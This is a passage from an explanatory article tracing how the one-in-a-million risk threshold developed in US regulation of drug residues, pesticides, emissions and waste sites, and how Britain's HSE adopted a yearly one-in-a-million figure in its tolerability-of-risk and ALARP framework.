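In its legal argument, the agency redefined "no residue" in the proviso to include any concentration of a drug in food below the one-in-a-million level. It did not rely on the de minimis principle, which a federal appeals court had refused to apply to the Delaney Clause earlier in 1987.

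### How the risk level determines the test

Feeding studies measure the effects of a drug in an animal's whole diet, while inspectors test small pieces of liver or muscle. The Code of Federal Regulations connects the two in four steps. The concentrations below are invented for illustration.

1. **Find the concentration in the whole diet.** The FDA calculates how much of the drug in the total diet of test animals corresponds to a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. It calls this concentration S₀. Suppose it is 1 part per billion.

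2. **Convert it to a concentration in meat.** People do not live on meat alone, so the residue in meat can be higher than the average for the whole diet. If meat makes up a third of the diet, as the FDA assumed in 1979, the permitted concentration in meat is 3 parts per billion. The regulation calls this Sₘ, and the FDA sets a value for each edible tissue.

3. **Choose something to measure.** An animal's body breaks a drug down into many compounds, and a routine test cannot measure them all. The company tracks how the residues decline after treatment stops, and the FDA selects one compound, the marker residue, and one tissue in which to look for it. Suppose that when the carcinogenic residues have fallen to 3 parts per billion, the marker in the liver has fallen to 0.6. This second figure is Rₘ. If the liver contains no more of the marker than that, the FDA can infer that the carcinogenic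 residues in every edible tissue are within their limits.

4. **Set the requirement for the test.** The company must supply a method that can detect the marker and confirm its identity at 0.6 parts per billion or below. If it cannot, the FDA will not approve the drug.

Farmers meet the standard by stopping the drug early enough before slaughter for the animal to clear it, and the label states the required waiting period. For milk and eggs, the company has to supply a comparable test. The FDA's guidance for applicants follows much the same order, from toxicity studies and a safe concentration to the test method and the waiting period.

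Merrill expected the 1979 criteria to require most tests to detect residues in the very low parts per billion, which most methods then approved could barely do or could not do at all. Under the criteria, a more potent carcinogen has a lower permitted concentration and therefore needs a more sensitive test. This requirement answered Rodricks's complaint that the FDA might allow more of a dangerous chemical because it was harder to detect.

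### "No residue" comes to mean no detectable residue

Under the 1987 definition, meat could count as having "no residue" even when the FDA's approved test detected some, if the test was more sensitive than it needed to be. Suppose the approved test in the example can detect the marker at 0.2 parts per billion, and an inspector uses it and finds 0.4 in a liver. Because that amount is below 0.6, the liver contained "no residue" under the rule.

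In 1995 the FDA and the EPA asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel whether the law allowed this. The office said it did not. It gave "no residue" its ordinary meaning and found no support for applying the phrase when an approved test had detected a residue, "however insignificant".

The agencies had asked two other questions, and the office sided with the FDA on both. It concluded that the FDA could reject a test that was too crude to detect residues at the one-in-a-million level. The law required companies to prove that an additive was safe, and accepting an inadequate test would mean presuming safety instead. Courts had held that the FDA could not use a trivial level of risk to escape the Delaney Clause, but the office reasoned that the agency could still consider the level of risk when rejecting a crude test, because the rejection left the ban on the drug in place. The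 office also concluded that the FDA did not have to replace an approved test whenever a better one became available.

The FDA took more than seven years to change its rules. In December 2002, its *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* deleted the 1987 definition. Since the change took effect in January 2003, a carcinogenic drug has qualified only if the approved test can detect no residue in the animal's meat, milk or eggs. The agency received no comments on the proposal. It expected very little extra cost, although farmers might have to wait longer before slaughtering animals treated with some drugs.

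In the example, the legal limit on the marker fell from 0.6 parts per billion, the level derived from the cancer risk, to 0.2, the lowest level the test could detect. Rodricks had complained in 1974 that chemists' skill was determining the safety standard. Under the 2002 rule, their skill determines it again, but only below a ceiling that the FDA calculates from the risk. A company now has a reason not to offer a better test than the FDA requires, because a test that could detect nothing below 0.5 parts per billion would also be acceptable and would allow more residue.

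### A default since 2012

The FDA's *Animal Drugs, Feeds, and Related Products; Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds* (2012) loosened the link between the legal standard and the one-in-a-million figure. The FDA had previously defined S₀ as the concentration that gives test animals a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. It now defines S₀ as the concentration that causes no significant increase in people's risk of cancer. When it uses its usual calculation, it assumes that the concentration posing a one-in-a-million lifetime risk to test animals meets this standard.

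The change was meant to let companies propose other ways of showing that a residue is safe without a separate set of definitions. The FDA argued that in 1987, too, it had cared more about the risk to consumers than about the specific number. One supporter of the change thought it would limit carcinogens in food animals to one in a million, and the agency replied that this was mistaken. Another person wanted to ban all carcinogens in animal food, even in minute quantities, and the FDA responded by pointing to the DES proviso. A company must still meet the one-in-a-million standard unless it obtains a waiver.

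As of August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations still uses the one-in-a-million figure to determine how sensitive a test must be. "No residue" means the marker is below the test's limit of detection. The rules cover new animal drugs, food and colour additives used in livestock, and requests to import food that contains residues of drugs not approved in the United States. They also apply to drugs already on the market. The FDA may waive the one-in-a-million calculation for a particular drug, but not the requirement for an approved test.

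That requirement can decide whether a drug stays on the market. In July 2020 the FDA (2020) proposed revoking the approved test for carbadox, a carcinogenic drug used in pig feed. The test measures a single marker, quinoxaline-2-carboxylic acid, to detect any carcinogenic residue of the drug. Without an approved test, a drug does not meet the DES proviso's conditions, even if its calculated cancer risk is below one in a million.

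## The figure spreads through US law, 1980 to today

The FDA chose one in a million to set how sensitive tests for drug residues in meat had to be. By the early 1990s the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was using the same number for factory emissions, pesticides and hazardous waste sites. Much of the pressure to put numbers on such risks came from a Supreme Court case about benzene, an ingredient of petrol that causes leukaemia.

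### The benzene decision

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a new limit on benzene in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure to a carcinogen is safe, so it required employers to reduce exposure as far as was feasible. The lead opinion held that OSHA had to find a "significant" risk of harm before it could call a workplace unsafe.

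The opinion left OSHA to decide what was significant and described the requirement as "not a mathematical straitjacket". It said that if a drink of chlorinated water carried a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant.

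The two examples differ by a factor of a million, and they use different units, because one is the risk from a single drink and the other from regular exposure. Five glasses of water a day for 70 years is about 128,000 drinks. At one in a billion per drink, the lifetime risk would be about 1 in 7,800. Taken literally, the Court's example of a trivial risk implies a lifetime risk more than a hundred times the FDA's level.

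The risk in dispute was much closer to the second example. Under one witness's hypothesis, the stricter limit would save two lives every six years in a workforce of 30,000, or about 1 in 2,000 for each worker over a 45-year career. The Court did not say whether such a risk was significant, and objected only that OSHA had not made a finding. It did not require the agency to calculate an exact probability, and it allowed cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

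The decision gave regulators "a major push" towards risk assessment, according to *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Callahan and Sexton, 2007). *Cancer risk management* (Travis, Richter and colleagues, 1987) reports that federal agencies used quantitative risk analysis in decisions on only eight chemicals between 1976 and 1980, but in 53 decisions from 1981 to 1985.

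But the ruling interpreted OSHA's statute, and other laws allowed stricter approaches. In a drinking-water case summarised by the Environmental Law Reporter (1987), an appeals court let EPA set recommended levels of zero for five known or probable carcinogens. EPA did not first have to find that the risk was significant.

### EPA turns one number into a range

EPA at first used risk assessment to choose which chemicals and industries to investigate, and only later to set standards (Rosenthal, Gray and Graham, 1992, *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*). Most environmental laws set the agency's goals in words rather than numbers. The Clean Air Act, for example, required it to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety".

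The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, interpreted that phrase in 1987. Its ruling, summarised in the same court's *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), drew on the benzene decision and held that a margin of safety did not require a risk-free environment. EPA had to decide "what risks are acceptable in the world in which we live" and set its limits accordingly.

Two years later EPA applied this reasoning to benzene emissions from industrial plants. EPA (1989) aimed to keep the lifetime risk at or below about one in a million for as many people as possible, and it set a presumptive ceiling of about 1 in 10,000 for the people with the greatest exposure. The Los Angeles Times (1989) put the most exposed group at about 300,000 people. If all of them had faced a risk at the ceiling, benzene would have caused about 30 cancers among them over a lifetime, compared with 0.3 at one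 in a million.

In 1989, Congress was considering stricter uses of the number. Rosenthal and colleagues describe House and Senate proposals that would have written "bright lines", or fixed numerical risk levels, into the emission standards for factories. The factory-closing bill that Ochert described dates from the same period. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 were milder and used a bright line only to trigger further consideration. EPA first sets standards based on the pollution controls an industry can achieve. If these leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, the agency must consider the remaining risk, but it does not have to bring everyone below that level.

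The Superfund programme, which cleans up hazardous waste sites, also adopted a range. Kelly traces it to a 1986 manual that told officials to aim for a lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million. The National Contingency Plan of 1990, the programme's main regulation, raised the lower end to one in a million and called that figure a "point of departure". Officials start from it, then consider the site's conditions and the available remedies, and can settle on any level up to 1 in 10,000, or in some circumstances a higher one. An EPA lawyer who helped draft the plan argued that a single strict level would have eliminated many remedies before anyone could compare them.

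According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, EPA generally treated a lifetime risk from pesticides of one in a million or lower as negligible. The same number had a different function in almost every programme.

| Programme | Function of one in a million | Consequence of a higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, animal drugs, 1977 | Limit | The FDA refuses approval |
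| EPA, pesticides in processed food, 1988 | Upper end of "negligible" risk | The Delaney Clause applies |
| EPA, benzene emissions, 1989 | Aim for as many people as possible | EPA may accept up to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Clean Air Act, 1990 | Trigger | EPA considers further standards |
| Superfund, 1990 | Starting point | EPA may accept up to 1 in 10,000, and sometimes more |

### The risks that agencies acted on

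To see what agencies did in practice, Travis and colleagues collected 132 federal decisions about carcinogens for which officials had a risk estimate before they decided. The study uses two upper-limit estimates. Individual risk is the chance that the most exposed person develops cancer from a lifetime of exposure. Population risk is the number of extra cancers among everyone exposed, which agencies expressed as deaths per year. These estimates could be far above the true numbers. The FDA's estimate for the sweetener saccharin was 1,200 deaths a year, but the agency said the true number could be anywhere from zero to 1,200.

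The researchers plotted one measure against the other and found two boundaries. Agencies always acted on risks above the upper boundary, whatever the cost, and never acted on risks below the lower one. Both boundaries were stricter when the risk to the population was larger.

| Population risk | Agencies always acted above | Agencies never acted below |
|---|---|---|
| Small | about 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
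| Large, with exposure across the whole United States | about 3 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |

Between the boundaries, agencies usually decided by cost, regulating when saving a life cost less than about $2 million and not when it cost more. Travis and colleagues cautioned that their data on this were limited.

The difference between the two rows makes sense if officials cared about total deaths as well as the risk to the most exposed person. A lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 would mean one extra cancer in a town of 10,000 people, but 23,000 across the 230 million Americans of the time. EPA cited the small number of expected deaths when it declined to regulate radioactive emissions from elemental phosphorus plants. It conceded that the risk to the most exposed people was relatively high and might alone have justified a rule, but weighed that risk against the expected deaths and other factors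 such as cost.

Some of the pattern comes from how agencies calculated population risk. In almost a third of the cases, they multiplied the highest individual risk by the number of people exposed, so population risk was not independent of individual risk. The number of people exposed, taken alone, was not strongly related to the likelihood of regulation in the 58 cases where Travis and colleagues could compare the two. The Reagan administration also made nearly all the decisions on which the boundaries are based. Travis and colleagues wrote that before 1980, regulators generally agreed that a lifetime risk of one in a million was negligible regardless of the number of people exposed. Every decision not to regulate a risk below the lower boundary came after 1983.

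The consistency that Travis and colleagues found does not mean officials were following a rule. The GAO reviewed three cases at the FDA and OSHA in 1987 and judged the scientific work generally adequate, but the basis for the regulatory decisions was unclear.

### Kelly's survey

In 1991 Kelly, a toxicology consultant, asked where the number had come from. She phoned the White House, EPA, the FDA, two former EPA administrators, environmental groups, law firms and many others. Someone at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions." No official at an agency that used one in a million could explain its basis or provide documentation for it. One person thought it matched the chance of being hit by lightning, and another called it a political decision that agencies had made in private.

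The answers show how loosely the number was by then connected to its source. Kelly traced it to the FDA's rules, and the agency had last published its reasons for the figure in 1987, only four years before the survey.

Kelly argued that other agencies had misunderstood the one-in-a-million figure. The FDA had meant it as a screening level for risks that were "essentially zero", she said, but the other agencies treated it as the highest risk that anyone should accept. She compared this to measuring a car's speed. If nobody could tell whether a car was completely still, an official might treat one mile per hour as stationary, but it would be absurd to make that the speed limit on a motorway.

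The analogy does not fit the FDA's own rule, which used one in a million as a limit from the start. Kelly claimed that the FDA refused to call that level acceptable, but as evidence she cited the 1973 proposal, which used 1 in 100 million. She also claimed that regulators did not apply one in a million to air pollution, although EPA's benzene rule and the 1990 Clean Air Act both used it.

Her case is stronger for hazardous waste. A drug company can often meet the FDA's limit by having farmers wait longer between the last dose and slaughter, but removing the last traces of a chemical from soil may cost millions of dollars. Kelly reported that the White House budget office would not approve one set of proposed waste incinerator rules that would have cost $288 million for each cancer prevented. Travis and colleagues found that agencies usually stopped regulating at less than a hundredth of that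 cost per life saved.

Kelly took a general "acceptable" level of 1 in 10,000 from the review by Travis and colleagues. They had found that level only where the population risk was small, and the figure for exposures across the whole country was still one in a million. But few people live near most waste sites, and Travis and colleagues thought 1 in 10,000 was appropriate for those sites. The National Contingency Plan also supports Kelly on this point, since it expressly makes one in a million a starting point.

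Critics have also said that the numerical approach protects people too little. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once*, a 2024 essay on long-lasting industrial chemicals, blames risk assessment for decades of delay, because agencies had to demonstrate a significant risk before they could regulate. EPA's reassessment of dioxin had gone on for more than thirty years and produced cancer estimates that differed a thousandfold. EPA's target range, from one in a million to 1 in 10,000, spans only a hundredfold, so for a chemical like dioxin the choice of estimate can matter more than the choice of target.

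### Courts refuse an exception for tiny risks

While EPA was developing a risk range around one in a million, the FDA tried to use the figure to relax the Delaney Clause itself. Congress had added a version of the clause for colour additives in 1960. In August 1986 the FDA approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, although both caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to users at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all 230 million Americans had faced these risks, the orange dye would have caused about 0.01 cancers over their lifetimes and the red dye about 26.

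The FDA called the risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk". It admitted that a literal reading of the clause would forbid the dyes, but claimed inherent authority to disregard de minimis risks, which it took to mean lifetime risks below one in a million. The consumer group Public Citizen sued. Peter Barton Hutt, who had proposed the one-in-a-million figure at the FDA, represented the cosmetics industry's trade association, which intervened in the case to defend the dyes.

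The D.C. Circuit agreed that the risks were trivial, assuming the estimates were right. It noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, and that the red dye posed a ninth of that risk. The court also explained that American law usually favours a de minimis exception, which lets an agency exempt a case if regulating it would achieve almost nothing, unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid".

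The court concluded, "with some reluctance", that Congress had been rigid about carcinogenic dyes. The law required the FDA to weigh several factors when judging a dye's other hazards, but to refuse approval once it had found that the dye caused cancer in animals. In 1960 a House committee had heard scientists propose letting officials permit minute amounts of a carcinogen, and had rejected the idea.

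The judges also suggested why Congress might have wanted such a strict rule. The public was alarmed about cancer, and several members of Congress thought the country could easily do without a few shades of lipstick. They added that Congress could reconsider if the science changed. But the court recognized that the rule could make people less safe. A company barred from using a dye with a one-in-20-million risk of cancer might switch to one with a one-in-10-million risk of fatal poisoning, which the law would allow.

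The FDA also argued that a dye with a trivial risk does not "induce cancer" in the legal sense. The court replied that this was the same exception in another form, since the agency had already found that both dyes caused cancer in valid animal tests.

The D.C. Circuit left open whether food additives should be treated the same way, and EPA soon tested the question with pesticides. The law allowed limited residues of carcinogenic pesticides on raw crops, and it allowed them in processed food as long as their concentration did not exceed the limit for the raw crop. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, as drying grapes into raisins may do, the residue counted as a food additive and the Delaney Clause applied.

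In 1988 EPA found that several approved pesticides, including benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, caused cancer. It still allowed these four in processed food because it considered the risk de minimis. The Ninth Circuit set that decision aside in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that the Delaney clause banned carcinogenic additives regardless of the degree of risk. The clause's history supported this reading, since Representative Delaney had proposed it partly because the FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food.

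EPA argued that a strict reading could ban one pesticide while allowing a more dangerous one that did not become concentrated during processing. The judges did not dispute this, but said any change was "for Congress to direct". In 1993 the Supreme Court let the ruling stand. EPA officials said at least 32 pesticides might be affected, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*.

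### Pesticides leave the Delaney Clause, and Red No. 3 does not

In 1996, the Food Quality Protection Act put pesticide residues in raw and processed food under a single safety standard, a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and exempted them from the Delaney Clause. Several newspapers reported that Congress had abolished the clause altogether. The lawyer Jim Turner disputed those reports, and the clause did remain in force for other food additives and for colours.

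One of those colours was Red No. 3, a cherry-red dye used in sweets and medicines. The Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, reported in the mid-1980s that the FDA's commissioner had claimed the power to approve it and nine other dyes on de minimis grounds. The court rejected that approach in *Public Citizen v. Young*, but the dye stayed in food for decades, even though studies had linked it to cancer in male rats. On 16 January 2025 the FDA issued an order revoking its approval for food and ingested drugs, and gave food manufacturers until January 2027 to comply. The agency said that the way Red No. 3 causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans, but that the Delaney Clause required it to act anyway.

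Shaheen expects manufacturers to challenge the order by arguing again that the clause has an exception for minimal risks. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws, which may encourage companies to try. But the D.C. Circuit did not defer to the FDA in 1987. It rejected the agency's argument for the exception because it found the intent of Congress clear. A manufacturer would have to persuade judges that the earlier court had misread the clause.

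## Britain adopts one in a million per year, 1977 to today

HSE developed its yearly figure for a different problem from the FDA's. British officials had to judge the danger to people who lived or worked near chemical plants and nuclear reactors, where the main fear was an accident. They compared the yearly chance of death from a plant with other yearly chances of death, so they didn't need to extrapolate from animal tests.

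HSE does not list the FDA in the references of either of its main documents on the subject, though it does list other American work. Its 1992 reading list includes an article on EPA's risk assessment guidelines, and in 2001 it cited a report by a presidential and congressional commission on risk. HSE's officials may well have known of the FDA's number, but they gave other sources for their own.

### Criteria from chemicals and radiation

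The chemical company ICI was already setting numerical risk limits in the 1970s. Gibson explains in *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* that chemical plants had grown so large during the 1960s that ICI could no longer rely on learning from past accidents. After one or two dangerous incidents, the company began studying each new project's hazards in advance. Its engineers drew fault trees, which start from an event such as an explosion and work backwards through the failures that could combine to cause it. They used the frequency of each failure to estimate the frequency of the explosion, and then the risk to people nearby.

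To compare risks, ICI counted deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, roughly the time 1,000 people spend at work over 40-year careers. The rate was 3.5 in the chemical industry, 40 in coal mining and 67 in construction. It was 3 for staying at home and 4,000 for rock climbing. Gibson's division proposed that hazards from chemical processes should cause no more than 2 deaths per 100 million hours among employees, or about 1 in 20,000 per worker per year. Gibson admitted that the choice was subjective. It was based on a comparison with other risks and on the aim of improving the company's own record.

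The public needed a lower limit than workers, because people outside the plant had no training or protective clothing and had not chosen the risk. But industrial accidents had killed so few of them that ICI had little data for comparison. Gibson suggested that 0.001 to 0.02 deaths per 100 million hours "ought to cause little public concern", and asked the conference how to choose a figure. For someone exposed all year round, the range is about 0.09 to 1.8 in a million per year. This includes one in a million, but Gibson did not propose that specific number.

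ICI's limit for employees also worked differently from HSE's later scheme. Gibson considered any risk below it acceptable. If a plant exceeded it, the company would compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents, and could keep the plant running if no cost-effective remedy existed. ICI set no higher limit above which a plant had to close.

In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommends radiation dose limits to governments, suggested that a yearly risk of death between one in a million and 1 in 100,000 would probably be acceptable to the public. In 1983 a study group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, observed that few people would spend their own money to reduce a risk as low as one in a million per year. That observation concerns risks people can reduce themselves. HSE later noted that people demand far lower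 levels for risks that others impose on them.

Citations partly connect the British threshold to the Royal Society. HSE's 1989 criteria for building near chemical plants drew on the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards, which had quoted the Royal Society's study group. The criteria set the risk of receiving a dangerous dose at one in a million for new housing, and at a stricter one in three million for developments with many highly susceptible people.

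The link to ICRP is less direct. HSE's advisers on the 1992 nuclear guidance included the director of the National Radiological Protection Board and one of his predecessors, so radiation specialists could influence the text. But the guidance cites ICRP's 1990 recommendations, not those of 1977.

### The Sizewell inquiry

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Sizewell in Suffolk, recommended in his 1986 report that HSE issue guidelines on "the tolerable levels of individual and social risk" from nuclear power. He thought the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety, and he wanted a document that the public, experts and Parliament could comment on.

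HSE called this attitude new. Until then, most discussion of the size of industrial risks was among experts. Some of them thought probabilities were too uncertain and too difficult for most people. Others said openly that the public only wanted to believe there was no risk, and that discussing it would provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

The first version of *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* appeared in February 1988, and HSE's parent commission published the public's comments that November. Michael Barnes then examined the document at the next big inquiry, which considered a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, and largely accepted it as clear and accurate. HSE revised it in 1992, partly to take account of his findings.

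The document distinguishes between tolerating a risk and accepting one. People tolerate a risk on the understanding that somebody will keep reducing it, while people who accept a risk are, as HSE put it, "prepared to take it pretty well as it is". This distinction let HSE set a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year for any member of the public, ten times the top of the range that ICRP had thought in 1977 the public would accept. HSE added that experts alone could not decide whether a risk was tolerable, and left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

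To give readers a sense of scale, HSE set out a ladder of yearly risks, each rounded to a power of ten.

| Yearly risk of death | HSE's example |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend |
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs within relatively risky industries such as mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents, for the general population |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the very safest parts of industry |
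| 1 in a million | Fire or explosion from gas at home |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning |

Some of these examples are rougher than others. The climbing figure appears to come from a 1961 estimate of one death per 25,000 hours, or about 1 in 96 a year for someone who climbs 260 hours a year. By 1992 HSE considered that estimate out of date for climbers with modern equipment. HSE's appendix gives a more exact gas figure of 1 in 1.1 million, which includes carbon monoxide poisoning as well as fires and explosions.

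### The three bands and their figures

HSE classes risks as unacceptable, tolerable or broadly acceptable. The boundary between unacceptable and tolerable is different for workers and the public. A separate figure for new nuclear stations lies within the tolerable range.

| Yearly risk of death | Function | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Upper limit for workers | The most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepts |
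| 1 in 10,000 | Upper limit for the public near a large industrial plant | At least ten times stricter than for workers |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near new nuclear stations | Barnes's finding, which new stations could broadly achieve |
| 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable level | A very small addition to the ordinary risks of life |

The limit for workers was in line with existing risks in British industry. HSE found that only fishermen and small groups such as helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers faced a risk above 1 in 1,000. The limit also matched the radiation rules of the time. HSE estimated that each millisievert, a unit of radiation dose, would cause 5 fatal cancers per 100,000 people. Officials had just limited workers in effect to 20 millisieverts a year, which carries a risk of 1 in 1,000 by that estimate. The average nuclear power station worker received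 about 1 millisievert a year, a risk of 1 in 20,000.

HSE argued that the limit had to be stricter for the public because people near a plant cannot choose whether to be exposed and some of them are especially vulnerable. It did not explain why the limit should be ten times stricter, though it pointed out that the resulting limit equalled the average risk of dying on the roads. The law at the time was laxer, allowing a member of the public to receive 5 millisieverts in a year, a risk of 1 in 4,000 on the new estimate. In practice, the departments that authorised radioactive discharges worked to a long-term average of 1 millisievert a year, a risk of 1 in 20,000.

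Barnes had proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE read this as his condition for approving Hinkley Point and declined to apply it to every industrial plant, so it became a benchmark for new nuclear stations. HSE also rejected his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant, except as a check for managers, because the average would depend on whether it included contractors and staff who did not work with radiation.

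HSE put forward the lowest figure more tentatively, saying that the broadly acceptable level "might be taken to be" one in a million. It reasoned that a risk of that size does not worry people or change their behaviour, provided there is some benefit and somebody takes proper precautions. The nuclear industry could already come close to this level. HSE estimated that most people living near a station that met its safety principles would face a risk of about one in a million per year from normal operation and accidents combined, though a handful might face slightly more than 1 in 100,000. HSE did not give this as a reason for the figure, but it probably made the figure easier to adopt.

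### How ALARP works between the limits

The higher the risk, the higher a cost must be relative to the safety benefit to count as grossly disproportionate under ALARP. Just below the upper limit, HSE expected considerable effort even for a marginal improvement, while near the bottom of the band, it might not be worth spending anything. HSE described the test as multiplying the value of the safety benefit by a factor that rises with the risk. No court had defined this factor, and HSE wrote that neither it nor industry wanted a definition, because both saw drawbacks in regulating by arbitrary numbers.

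The calculation also needs a monetary value for preventing a death. Gibson had suggested £100,000 to £1 million, when road planners used £39,300. By 2001 HSE was using about £1 million, and twice that for deaths from cancer. These values are based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay £10 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1 million to prevent one expected death.

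At that price, removing a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 is worth £100 a year for each person exposed, and removing a risk of one in a million is worth £1. If a plant exposes ten neighbours to the one-in-a-million risk, removing it is worth £10 a year, and almost any precaution will cost more than that, even after a generous multiplier is applied to the £10. If a million people face the same risk, removing it is worth £1 million a year. A risk can therefore be broadly acceptable for each person while a precaution against it is still good value.

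HSE made little use of such calculations for reactor design, because the chances and consequences of severe accidents were too uncertain. Its inspectors looked at sequences of failures instead. In one simplified example, the main pumps supplying water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years, and the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times it is needed, so the chance of both failing together is about 1 in 10 million per year. An inspector would ask for nothing more unless a single event could disable both.

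The inspector then considers a milder sequence, in which the reactor shuts down correctly but the emergency pumps fail to remove the remaining heat. If the chance of this is above 1 in 10 million per year, the plant probably needs a second emergency system. But a power cut could stop two electric systems at once, so the inspector may want one of them to run on steam. ALARP in this form is mostly an argument about engineering, and the inspector uses the numbers to decide where to look for weaknesses.

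### Whether the duty ends at one in a million

In 1992 HSE came close to saying that an employer's duty to improve stopped at a risk of one in a million per year. Below that level, it wrote, it would not be reasonable to consider further improvements "if these involved a cost". The operator only had to maintain its precautions and satisfy the regulator that the risk would be that low in practice.

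Under HSE's stricter 2001 guidance, employers must still take reasonably practicable precautions when the risk is below one in a million. HSE will probably stop pressing them for further precautions at that level, but they are not exempt from the law. This continuing duty usually makes little difference, because few precautions are worth their cost when the risk is so low. It matters when a precaution is very cheap or protects a great many people.

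HSE expects employers to follow recognised good practice even when the calculated risk is low. If good practice requires a guard on a machine, the employer must fit one, even if each worker spends only a few minutes near the machine. HSE also refused to let companies lower the calculated risk by periodically replacing workers so that nobody was exposed for long.

### From reactors to other workplaces

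HSE had begun to apply the nuclear scheme to other major industrial hazards by 1992. In May 1999 it proposed a version for all the risks it regulated. HSE reported that none of the more than 150 responses identified an area where the criteria would cause difficulty. The final text, published in 2001 as *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, kept one in a million as the boundary of the broadly acceptable band for both workers and the public. The numbers applied only to risks of death, and HSE described them as "merely guidelines" to be interpreted with common sense. It used a separate criterion for accidents that could kill 50 or more people.

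HSE justified one in a million by comparing it with the background risk of death, but the comparison is much less favourable for children. According to HSE's own statistics, a girl aged 5 to 14 had a 1 in 8,696 chance of dying in a given year. A one-in-a-million risk would raise her risk of death by almost 1%, compared with a hundredth of 1% for the average person.

HSE's other argument was that activities with such low risks often make life safer overall. Electricity kills roughly one person in a million each year, but it saves many more lives by providing heat and light and running hospital equipment. This is a good reason to accept the risk from electricity, but it would still be a good reason if electricity killed ten times as many people, so it does not explain why the boundary should be one in a million rather than one in 100,000.

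Most British workers faced risks above the boundary. Between 1996 and 2001, the average employee had a 1 in 125,000 chance per year of dying in an accident at work. The table shows part of the range HSE reported.

| Industry | Yearly risk of death | Multiple of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Mining and quarrying of energy materials | 1 in 9,200 | 109 |
| Construction | 1 in 17,000 | 59 |
| All manufacturing | 1 in 77,000 | 13 |
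| Services | 1 in 333,000 | 3 |
| Electrical and optical equipment | 1 in 500,000 | 2 |

Every industry on HSE's list had an average risk in the tolerable band. The safest had twice the broadly acceptable risk, and the most dangerous had about a ninth of the 1 in 1,000 limit for workers. HSE conceded that the upper limits "rarely bite", because they came from the activities that were hardest to control. A hazard serious enough to reach them would also usually cause public concern, which HSE said often influenced the decision more.

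HSE also considered public concern, treating a hazard as insignificant only if the risk was extremely low or negligible and caused no public concern. It gave the example of a ban on employing people under 18 in certain lead-smelting and battery-making jobs, which it kept partly because the public still objected to young people doing that work.

HSE did not use the scheme's figures to set limits for hazardous chemicals at work, explaining that scientists usually knew too little to convert a level of exposure into a probability of cancer, asthma or dermatitis. Where a substance had serious effects and no identifiable safe threshold, HSE set a maximum exposure that employers could reasonably achieve even in the work where exposure was hardest to control. Employers then had to reduce exposure below the maximum as far as was reasonably practicable. HSE stated that these limits did not correspond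 to its numerical risk levels. Britain thus regulated carcinogenic chemicals at work largely without the one-in-a-million threshold, which the FDA had adopted specifically for such chemicals.

### Guidelines that companies treat as rules

HSE wrote the 2001 document to explain its own decisions, and warned employers who wanted to copy its approach to allow for their different circumstances. Companies nevertheless use it. In April 2019, for example, the energy company Vattenfall submitted HSE's guidance as evidence at the planning examination for an extension to its Thanet offshore wind farm.

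Chemical sites may set their own risk criteria. But Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), who are safety consultants, report in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that these sites usually have to show that their criteria are at least as strict as HSE's. They also argue that companies often use the numbers wrongly. They focus on layer of protection analysis, a simple method for deciding whether a plant needs an automatic safety system and how reliable the system must be.

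The method examines one accident at a time, while a limit on individual risk covers everything that might kill the person. If twenty possible accidents each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing a worker, each looks broadly acceptable alone, but together they give a risk of 20 in a million per year. A company therefore has to divide the limit among the accidents before it uses the method.

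Engineers had known for decades that a single risk needs a stricter limit than the total. At ICI, Gibson recommended a limit of 2 deaths per 100 million hours for all the process risks to an employee if the company had identified them all, but only 0.4 for any single risk if it had not. In 1992, nuclear inspectors at HSE had a similar rule for one class of serious radioactive release. They wanted the total chance to be no more than one in a million per reactor per year, with no single sequence of faults contributing more than a tenth of that.

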